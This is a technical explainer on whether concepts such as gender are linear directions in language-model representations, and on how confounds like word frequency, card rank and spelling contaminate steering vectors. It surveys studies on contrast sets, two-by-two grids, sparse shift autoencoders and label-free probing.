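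A random parent gives a large negative cosine whether or not the model encodes any hierarchy, so another control is better. Mammal words are also animal words, and this overlap alone produces right angles, even with shuffled vectors. The researchers reduced the overlap by estimating each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words. The real vectors stayed close to right angles, while the shuffled ones moved to a cosine of about −0.2.

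Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, applied the same estimator to mathematical concepts in two DeepSeek models released in 2025 and did not find the right angles that the theory predicts. Because Gangloff's concepts have names of several tokens and come from whole texts, the study did not repeat the original test but tried to extend its result, and the result did not hold.

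The 2024 paper also reports how much steering affects concepts it is not meant to change. It gives the average changes in log odds over many word pairs, with standard deviations.

| Steering direction | Effect on the target | Effect on a narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal against reptile: −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal against food: 0.38 ± 1.54 |
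| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete against player: −0.15 ± 1.14 |

Steering has the intended effect on average but is less precise for individual words. With a standard deviation of 1.22, the odds of a particular reptile word against a particular mammal word typically change by a factor of about 3, up or down. If gender steering is similar, its effect on a single pair of unrelated words could be large even when the average effect is zero.

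### Earlier layers

All of these theorems concern the last layer, where the softmax links context vectors to output vectors. Park and colleagues say that whitening works only there, and they leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open question. This gap is significant because most steering happens in the middle of a model. According to Lee and colleagues, probes and steering worked best in the middle layers in experiments on sentiment, political views and several other features, and nobody has explained why linear structure should be clearest there.

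Lee and colleagues note that one can connect measurement and steering at any layer without the softmax. If a feature's value is the dot product of the internal vector with v, adding αv to the internal vector raises that value by α|v|². But this is true of every vector v, including a random one, so it doesn't show whether v represents a concept.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, looked for parallelograms in the intermediate layers of Llama 2. Vectors in these layers contain a word's spelling as well as its meaning, and they suspected that the spelling was obscuring the parallelograms. Earlier work had identified some attention heads that copy the meaning of a word and others that copy its exact tokens. Each head has a matrix that determines what it extracts from a vector. They summed the matrices of the top 80 meaning-copying heads and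 multiplied each word's vector by the sum.

They then tested sums such as Athens − Greece + China, which should give "Beijing". Accuracy was 80% after the transformation, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The transformation also improved accuracy for family pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt". For spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding", the heads that copy tokens worked better. Keeping only 256 of the transformation's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the relevant information occupies a small part of the space.

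This helps explain why Liu and colleagues found so little parallelogram structure in whole internal vectors. The test is also fairer than fitting a transformation to known analogies, because the heads were chosen for copying words and not for solving analogies. The program chose only among words in the same task, which is easier than searching a whole vocabulary. But the words in the question apparently remained available as answers, which makes the task harder. The researchers report that wrong answers were often one of these words.

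Separating meaning from spelling removes the change from k to q as a confound in the king–queen difference, but leaves confounds in meaning. Differences in who rules, which card is higher and which chess piece is stronger would presumably all remain in the part of the space that these heads read.

Some relations may have no simple linear form at all. Lee and colleagues describe work by Jack Merullo and others (2025) on the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, which tested whether one matrix W and one vector b could turn the internal vector of a subject into that of the related object:

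h(object) = W h(subject) + b

This is more flexible than word arithmetic, which only adds a fixed vector. It worked for relations whose words often occur together in the training text, such as countries and capitals, and failed for rarer combinations, such as companies and their chief executives. An earlier study had found that models recalled both kinds of fact well, so missing facts alone do not explain the failure.

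Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair and still found most of the analogies. Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the newer finding, because the relations differ. "She" and "her" occur near female words of all kinds, whereas little in the text about one company helps to identify another company's chief executive. The newer finding is also a correlation, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether frequent co-occurrence causes the linear form. For king and queen, which writers often mention together, both lines of work suggest that some linear relation is likely, but they don't identify which one.

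### Steered vectors turned back into text

A list of likely next words shows only part of what a steering vector changes. To see more, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (*Intervention Lens*, 2024) used a text encoder called GTR-base to convert short biographies from the internet into one vector each, and altered each vector to change the person's gender. A second model, trained to reconstruct texts from their vectors, then wrote the biography that each altered vector represented.

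One biography described Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer who handled "a variety of different issues". After the change from male to female, it described Ms. Wax, who practiced employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. With a stronger version of the change, the biography described a lawyer working in "all areas of family law", including child custody.

The researchers saw similar shifts across thousands of biographies. Changing male to female made "domestic" and "maternal" more common and "hardware" and "enterprise" less common, and often replaced the title "Dr." with "Ms". Changing female to male made "developer" more common. Human readers judged 86% of the male biographies to be about women after the change, compared with 10% before.

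Some of the altered details are reconstruction errors unrelated to gender, such as the date of Wax's award changing from 2017–2018 to 2016. To account for these errors, the researchers compared word frequencies in the gender-changed biographies with those in biographies reconstructed without changing the gender. The changes in vocabulary are therefore stronger evidence than the changes in one lawyer's biography.

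The method behind these changes gave the vectors of men's biographies the same average and spread as those of women's biographies, without using counterfactual pairs. Men and women in the collection had different jobs, so the method also learned differences in occupation. A direction built from "uncle" and "aunt" might include less of the occupational difference, but finding out how much would require checking the rest of the text, not just whether "king" changed to "queen".

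### Claims about one model and one layer

The results so far come from output vectors, intermediate layers and a text encoder, and they use several definitions of gender. Lee and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask in general whether concepts are directions. Some models represent the days of the week as a circle, so not every feature is linear. It is almost impossible to refute the weaker claim that some features are linear, because anyone can reply that a counterexample was not one of them.

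The claim that a model represents a feature linearly can be tested once a researcher has named the model, layer, data and labelling rule, as Lee and colleagues recommend, and has set a tolerance for error. The feature is linearly represented at that layer if some linear function of the internal vector predicts the labels within that tolerance. To test whether the model also uses the feature, the researcher must change the vector and check whether the output changes as expected.

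The main result of the 2023 experiments is that 11 single-token gender pairs share a direction in the output vectors of Llama 2 7B, and that a steering vector computed from this direction promotes female words at the last layer. This doesn't show that the same pairs give a gender direction in the model's middle layers, or that a different model has one.

There is little evidence on this point from newer models. The published tests of gender pairs described here used Llama 2 and Gemma-2B, and repeating them requires access to a model's output vectors, which companies usually keep private for their strongest models. Gangloff's experiments on the DeepSeek models are relevant to the wider assumption that a direction which measures a concept will also steer it. Gangloff took the average internal vector for texts about a mathematical concept, subtracted the average over all concepts, and added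 the result while the model was writing. On the larger model, steering towards a related, broader concept changed that concept's measured value only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55. Even at those strengths, the content changed little, and only where the concept was already relevant. Higher strengths made the text incoherent.

Gangloff also calculated the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. In the smaller model, its cosine with the measuring direction was between −0.06 and 0.11 for mathematical concepts with single-token names, close to what unrelated directions would give. For emotions, it averaged 0.06. These low cosines are consistent with the theory of Park and colleagues, which relates g and h through the covariance matrix and doesn't require them to have a high ordinary cosine. But they mean that adding a direction that tracks a concept in one of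 these models won't necessarily produce the concept in the text.

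## Contrast sets that vary one concept at a time

If another property changes along with gender in every pair on a list, it ends up in the averaged direction, and adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove it. An alternative is to build a contrast set, a group of words or texts in which gender varies while other specified properties stay the same or balance out.

### Minimal pairs and balanced lists

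The strictest design is the minimal pair, two items that differ in one respect only. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, give a formal version. Describe each item by its values on k concepts, z₁ to z_k. Two items z and z′ form a counterfactual pair for a change from a to b in concept i if

zᵢ = a, z′ᵢ = b, and zⱼ = z′ⱼ for every other concept j

Sentence templates come close to varying one concept at a time. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, made 100 pairs for each concept by putting different subjects into a template, as in "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For the image pairs, they started from one picture and used an image-editing model to make the person happier in one copy and sadder in another, with instructions to keep the pose, framing and background.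 They inspected every pair and redid the failures, which made up less than 5% of the pairs.

Nobody can edit "king" into a word that differs from it in gender alone, because each word in a vocabulary comes with all its other properties. A balanced list accepts that every pair differs in other ways and makes those differences cancel. Take word frequency, and suppose that each difference vector is

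dᵢ = g + hᵢ f + eᵢ

Here g is the change in gender, hᵢ is the logarithm of the female word's frequency divided by the male word's, f is the change in the vector per unit of h, and eᵢ is specific to the pair. The mean contains g plus f times the average h. Calculated from Chiang and colleagues' published word counts, h is −1.44 for king and queen and −0.93 for man and woman. Adding pairs whose female word is more common, such as widower and widow or groom and bride, can bring the average h to zero. This removes the effect of frequency from the mean, even though the words in each pair still differ in frequency.

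A researcher could also estimate f from the variation in h and subtract it. This fails if h is the same in every pair, and it works badly if h varies little. With only king–queen and man–woman, the estimate of g is

(woman − man) − 1.8 × [(queen − king) − (woman − man)]

The correction treats every difference between the two pairs, including card rank, as an effect of frequency and multiplies it by 1.8. Using pairs on both sides of zero is much safer.

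### The two-by-two grid

When the aim is to separate two concepts, the usual design has one item for each combination of their values:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Royal | king | queen |
| Not royal | man | woman |

Three effects can be computed from the four vectors:

gender = ½ [(queen − king) + (woman − man)]

royalty = ½ [(king − man) + (queen − woman)]

interaction = ½ [(queen − king) − (woman − man)]

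The gender effect compares a pair of female words with a pair of male words. Each pair has one royal word, so royalty cancels out. Gender cancels out of the royalty effect in the same way. The interaction measures how much the change from male to female depends on whether the words are royal. The interaction would be zero if the vectors formed an exact parallelogram.

In the invented space with coordinates for female, royal and card rank, the gender effect is (2, 0, −0.2), the royalty effect is (0, 1, 0.4) and the interaction is (0, 0, −0.2). The gender effect is the average of two pairs, as before, and still includes some card rank. The grid helps because it also gives the interaction, and a nonzero interaction would reveal a problem even to someone who could not see the coordinate labels.

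In a real model, noise alone makes the interaction differ from zero, so one grid isn't enough. Other grids could use prince, princess, boy and girl, or the French words roi, reine, homme and femme. If the interactions from several grids point in similar directions, gender probably has a different effect among royal words, perhaps because queens are often the wives of kings. If they point in unrelated directions, they are more likely to reflect peculiarities of individual words.

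The grid doesn't separate gender from a confound that changes with it in both rows. "Queen" is rarer than "king" and "woman" is rarer than "man", so the gender effect fully includes the drop in frequency, which barely changes the interaction.

### Telling gender from card rank

Gender and card rank can't fill a grid like this, because a pack has no female card of the king's rank. But other words vary one property without the other:

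| Change | Gender | Card rank |
|---|---|---|
| duke to duchess | male to female | none |
| ten to nine | none | one card down |
| king to queen | male to female | one card down |
| king to jack | none | two cards down |

Let g be duchess − duke and r be nine − ten. One can then look for the amounts a and b that bring a g + b r as close as possible to queen − king. They solve two equations:

(queen − king) · g = a (g · g) + b (r · g)

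(queen − king) · r = a (g · r) + b (r · r)

If the king–queen difference encodes gender but not card rank, b should be about zero. In the invented space, where a duke and a duchess differ only in gender and each step down in card rank is the same size, a and b are both 1.

A single pair gives a noisy estimate, so both directions should be averaged over several pairs. For rank, the pairs should not share words. Averaging the steps from ten to nine, nine to eight and eight to seven gives (seven − ten)/3, because the middle words cancel and add no information. Ten to nine, eight to seven and six to five would be a better list. For gender, the list should include pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt" along with "duke" and "duchess", because a duchess is often a duke's wife, so that pair has the same confound of ruler and spouse as king and queen.

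"Ten" and "nine" are mostly used as ordinary numbers, however, and a model may not place court cards on the same line as numbers. In that case b could be zero even though queen − king contains a card-rank component of its own. The jack offers a way round this. It is a male card as far below the queen as the king is above her, so the midpoint of "king" and "jack" has the queen's rank. The contrast

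queen − ½ (king + jack)

therefore changes gender and leaves rank alone, provided the two steps are equal. In the invented space it is (2, 0.25, 0). Card rank has gone, and some royalty has come in because a jack is less royal than a king or queen.

Researchers can use the same words to test a steering vector h. Adding h to a language model's context vector changes the log odds of "duchess" against "duke" by h · (γ(duchess) − γ(duke)), and of "nine" against "ten" by h · (γ(nine) − γ(ten)). If each word is a single token, they can calculate both changes from the output vectors γ without generating any text. A pure gender vector would change the first log odds and barely change the second.

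### Sentences that fix the sense

Another approach is to use context to select one sense of "queen" instead of looking for words that have only one. A vocabulary vector combines the playing card and monarch senses, but the vectors a language model computes as it processes text can distinguish "queen" in "the queen of hearts" from "queen" in "the queen addressed Parliament".

Putting "king" and "queen" into both sentences gives a second grid, with gender in the columns and sense in the rows. Call the difference between the vectors for the two words D_card in the card sentence and D_monarch in the Parliament sentence. Anything that depends only on the spelling of the words, such as the change from k to q, should be much the same in both. Subtracting one difference from the other removes it:

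D_card − D_monarch

The remainder is whatever changes with the sense, which could include card rank on one side and political power on the other. D_monarch alone should contain less card rank than the vocabulary difference, but it still contains the spelling.

In most large language models, the vector at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In "the queen of hearts" and "the queen addressed Parliament", the text up to "queen" is identical, so the vectors at "queen" are identical. The words that determine the sense of "queen" have to come first, as in "from the suit of hearts she drew the queen", or the researcher has to read the vector at a later word. Zeng and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the word that differs at the end of each sentence.

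Sentences can also introduce confounds. Britain had a queen from 1952 to 2022, so "the queen addressed Parliament" may suggest a different period from "the king addressed Parliament". Using many sentences about different countries and centuries would reduce this confound.

### When pairs identify a concept

All these designs rely on a person to say what each pair varies. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) ask what a program could learn from pairs that differ in several unknown concepts. Two descriptions of spectacles, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", differ in attractiveness, colour and texture but share a shape and an object. The program gets no labels showing which of these changed.

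The theory assumes that the model represents concepts linearly. If aⱼ is the true direction for concept j and δⱼ is how much that concept changes within a pair, the difference between the two vectors is

Σ δⱼ aⱼ

with the sum running over the concepts that vary somewhere in the data. Concepts that never vary within a pair drop out. An autoencoder is a program that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Trained on these differences, with one number per varying concept, it can reconstruct them perfectly. It needs the true directions to be linearly independent, and the changes in the data to be varied enough to span all combinations.

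Joshi and colleagues prove that perfect reconstruction identifies the concepts only up to an invertible matrix L. The direction the program learns for its kth number is

Σ Lⱼₖ aⱼ

which can contain every concept in the data. Gender and royalty show why. Suppose a pair changes gender by x and royalty by y, so that its difference is x g + y r. The same vector can be written as

½(x + y) (g + r) + ½(x − y) (g − r)

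A program that learned g + r and g − r would therefore reconstruct every pair as well as one that learned g and r. But steering with g + r would make a text more female and more royal at once. We can't use reconstruction error to tell the two solutions apart, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

Joshi and colleagues choose between them by adding a sparsity constraint, which makes the program describe each difference with as few changes as possible. A pair that differs only in gender needs one change with g and r but two with g + r and g − r. They prove that, under two further conditions, the sparse solution recovers each concept's own direction, but not the order or scale of the directions.

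One condition is that, for every concept k, the pairs that leave k unchanged must between them change all the other concepts. With three concepts, the condition holds even if every pair changes two of them, as long as all three combinations occur, because for each concept some pairs change only the other two. With two concepts, some pairs must change only the first and some only the second. Gender and card rank meet the condition if the data include both duke–duchess and ten–nine. If "female" and "rarer" always go together, the condition fails and the method can't separate them.

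The other condition is that the sizes of the changes vary continuously. Word pairs probably violate it, because gender changes by about the same amount in most of them. Suppose gender (g) and card rank (r) each change by exactly one step, and 80% of pairs change both, 10% change only gender and 10% change only rank. Describing a pair with g and r takes 1.8 changes on average. Describing it with r and the mixture g + r takes only 1.1, because the mixture covers most pairs in a single change, so the sparsest description uses the wrong directions. If the step sizes varied freely, a pair that changed both concepts would need two changes under either description. The description with the mixture would then average 1.9 changes, and the true directions would be sparser at 1.8.

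The experiments mostly used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Joshi and colleagues scored each method by how closely its learned dimensions correlated with the true concepts, where 1 is perfect. On gender words, their method scored 0.90, against 0.82 to 0.85 for four ordinary sparse autoencoders and 0.87 for a probe trained on labels. The scoring treated gender as the only thing that changed, so any confound that changed with it would have counted as gender. A more informative test used two correlated concepts, with pairs that each changed only one. On this test, the new method scored 0.90, the probe 0.77 and the ordinary autoencoders 0.50 to 0.58. On real biographies labelled by gender and profession, the probe scored 0.97 and the new method 0.82, so labels remain valuable when the text is messy.

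### Consistent features that are not the target

Research on truth provides a warning about relying on consistency across pairs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to find out what a model takes to be true without using any labelled answers. It turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method, contrast-consistent search, fits a probe p that assigns a probability to each text. It removes the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No", then minimises

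[p(yes text) − (1 − p(no text))]² + min{p(yes text), p(no text)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the probe is confident. The paper argued that few features of a language model other than truth would meet these requirements.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet both the consistency and confidence conditions. Let h be 1 for questions that mention an animal and 0 for the rest, and set p(yes text) = h and p(no text) = 1 − h. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The theorem shows that the loss does not favor truth over other such features, but not that training will find a probe for one of them.

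They then tested what training does find by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film-review prompt given to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Three label-free methods had previously classified the reviews as positive or negative with high accuracy, but with the extra words their accuracy fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Two of the methods sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and contrast-consistent search did so perfectly for many of its random starting points.

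In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the label-free methods predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may have detected only whether Alice's word, "positive" or "negative", matched the label at the end of the prompt. A probe trained on the correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the vectors still contained the sentiment, but the label-free methods picked out whatever stood out most.

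A list of gender pairs has more information than this, because the researcher puts the male word first each time. But if the female word is also rarer in every pair, that order labels frequency as accurately as it labels gender.

### Confounds planted in steering vectors

In a real list of words, nobody knows how much of a direction comes from a confound, but an experimenter can measure the effect of a confound they add on purpose. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, did this with ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They sorted the example texts into five topics and made two sets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the examples from a single topic. Their basic steering vector was the average internal vector for the target concept minus the average over all concepts.

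| Method | Texts used | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic vector | natural mix | 0.565 |
| Basic vector | 90% one topic | 0.306 |
| Projected vector | 90% one topic | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction removed | 90% one topic | 0.583 |

The score combines how strongly the output expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The skew in topics reduced the basic vector's score by nearly half because it was mainly a topic vector, with a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. After projection, the cosine was 0.071.

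The projection doesn't require anyone to label the topics. For each concept c, Xenos and colleagues compute a matrix S(c) that records how far the concept's examples spread from a common centre in every direction. For a target concept t and n other concepts, they form

S(t) − (r/n) Σ S(c)

where r sets the strength of the penalty. They keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues, along which the target's examples spread widely and those of the other concepts do not, and project the steering vector onto them. Topic varies in the examples of every concept, so the method removes it. It should not remove a confound that varies only among the target's examples. The experimenters also found their topics by clustering the model's own internal vectors, which probably made topic easier to remove as a direction than a confound from ordinary life would be.

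In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, Ekin and Gandelsman (2026) computed an age direction for steering generated images from prompts such as "a shot of a young woman" and "a shot of an old man". Steering a picture along it changed the person's apparent gender as well as their age. They then used "young person" and "old person", and averaged only the vectors for "young" and "old" instead of those for the whole prompt. The new direction changed age with less effect on gender. The evidence is a row of example pictures without measurements. They also made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. "Person" could also lean towards one gender in the text encoder. A grid of young woman, old woman, young man and old man would not rely on "person" being gender-neutral.

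### A steering vector that followed the answer label

Confounds can also arise by accident. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to label conclusions as "entailment" or "contradiction". It answered "entailment" every time, so it was almost always right about rules such as "if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice", and always wrong when the correct answer was "contradiction".

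They computed a steering vector in the standard way, from the difference between the model's average internal vectors on items it got right and items it got wrong. Steering raised accuracy to 100% when they applied it only to the contradiction items, as if it had repaired the model's reasoning. They then applied it to 500 items the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

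The vector had encoded the answer label. Nearly all the items the model got right had one label and nearly all those it got wrong had the other, so comparing right with wrong items also compared the two labels. Adding the vector only at the final answer word gave the full improvement, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning gave none, which supports this explanation.

The audit used a steering strength of 1.5. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength fixed the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but their table shows perfect accuracy on the whole benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1. Their conclusion is therefore better supported at 1.5 than at lower strengths.

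A shuffled control did not expose the problem. When the researchers assigned "right" and "wrong" to the items at random, the resulting vector also achieved 100% on the contradiction items, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. They say the shuffled groups still differed in their labels, but random assignment should give both groups roughly the same mix, so the difference between them should be small. The shuffled vector more likely worked because they rescaled every vector to length 1. A small leftover difference tends to lie along the direction in which the internal vectors vary most, here presumably the label, and rescaling makes it as strong as the unshuffled vector. A shuffled control helps show that a direction depends on the intended concept only when the real direction does better than the shuffled one.

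### Which texts, which word and what to subtract

Mathematical concepts have exact definitions against which a direction can be checked. Gangloff tested whether concept vectors can be used to sort objects into the right categories. The integers form an abelian group under addition because adding two of them gives the same result in either order. The ways of rearranging three objects also form a group, but a non-abelian one, because the order of two rearrangements can change the result. These examples make a good contrast because both are groups and only one is abelian.

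The concept vector from the steering experiments was poor at separating members of a concept from non-members. This vector is the average over a concept's texts, read at their last token, minus the average over all concepts. It ranked a true member above a non-member with a probability between 0.44 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. The texts about rearrangements even scored higher on "abelian group" than the texts about integers.

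Another difference of averages worked much better. Gangloff used questions of the form "Is x an abelian group?", read the vector at the name of the object, and subtracted the average for non-members from the average for members. This direction scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on objects left out of the calculation, so the model did represent membership and the first method had missed it. The two methods differ in their texts, in the token they read and in what they subtract, so the comparison doesn't show which choice matters most. Gangloff suggests testing every combination.

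Even the better direction got at most two of six closely matched contrasts right on texts that described an object without naming its category. A direction can have a good average score and still fail on the pairs that isolate the concept.

Gangloff also compared the model with simple word statistics, an easy way to check for vocabulary confounds. A representation based on which words and word pairs occur in a text separated the concepts with a score of 0.98, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for the concept vectors. Good separation of texts by subject is therefore not evidence that a vector contains more than the subject's vocabulary.

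### Cells with no word

Some combinations in a grid have no examples. In the study by Yuan and Vlachos, the model got none of the 4,957 contradiction items right, which left one cell empty. They therefore could not balance the two groups so that both contained the same share of each label, although they list balancing among the methods that their audit could evaluate.

For cards, a different pack can help. The Spanish pack has a king, a knight and a jack, so its second court card is male, and a passage about Spanish cards could supply the male card of the queen's rank. For political power, phrases fill the grid where single words can't:

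| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | king | queen regnant |
| Married to the ruler | prince consort | queen consort |

A grid of phrases that use words such as "regnant" separates gender from the position of ruler or spouse, which the pair "king" and "queen" alone does not. However, "regnant" is rare, and the phrases differ in length. Phrases also have no output vector of their own, so the grid works only for vectors that a model computes while processing text.

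A grid whose missing corner was calculated with the parallelogram rule can't provide evidence that the rule holds, because the rule assumes that the interaction is zero.

### Confounds that nobody listed

Designers can balance only the properties they think of. As a precaution, they can test the direction on a kind of material not used to build it, where an unnoticed confound may no longer correlate with the concept.

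Sonthalia and colleagues tested 46 models that turn images into vectors to see whether the change from two to three has the same direction in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. Within one kind of image, the differences were always more parallel than those of random image pairs. Across kinds, they were more parallel in only 46.9% of cases. The cross-kind figure was 18.3% for dry to wet and 81.7% for ancient to modern. Some models therefore had several directions for "one more", each consistent within one kind of image.

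A gender direction could apply only to the kind of words used to build it. One built from titles such as "duke" and "duchess" should therefore be tested on family words, animals and first names. If it fails there, it may contain something peculiar to titles, or the model may represent gender differently in different parts of the vocabulary. If it works there, it still may not represent gender, because a confound such as word frequency can transfer too. For example, the female word is the rarer one in both "king" and "queen" and "lion" and "lioness".

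What to leave out therefore matters more than the number of examples. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. The two stories in each pair started from the same set-up, to hold other things constant. The researchers treat each pair of opposites as the unit, because contrasting the same concept with a different opposite gives a different direction.

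They found that telling the two kinds of story apart takes far fewer examples than estimating a direction reliably. With eight stories on each side, a direction ranked an unseen story correctly against one of the opposite kind 81 to 93% of the time. But two directions built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Accuracy on new examples is therefore a poor guide to whether a different list of stories would give a similar direction.

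The directions also worked almost perfectly on languages, genres and a story-writing model that the researchers had left out. But all the stories for a pair of opposites followed the same one-sentence description of the contrast. If that description also made the honest characters kinder, they would be kinder in every language and genre. The researchers found examples of every concept in real conversations and web pages too, which is a stronger test because nobody wrote those texts from the description.

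Zeng and colleagues took steering vectors for eight concepts, not including gender, from text and used them to steer images, and the reverse, in models that generate both. On average, in the best of three models, text vectors had 84% of the effect of image vectors on images, and image vectors had 74% of the effect of text vectors on text. Spelling and word frequency probably don't explain this transfer, since images have neither. Associations that occur in both text and images would still transfer, so an age vector could also make people male.

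Researchers can measure what else a vector changes without finding a domain where the confound is absent. Yuan and Vlachos recommend testing on tasks that the model already does well, recording how often it gives each answer, and comparing the vector with a crude baseline that simply makes the target word more likely. For a vector built from king and queen, the baseline is a fixed bonus for the word "queen". A gender vector should beat this baseline by also making "duchess" more likely relative to "duke", without changing the relative likelihood of "nine" and "ten" or of common words and their rarer synonyms.
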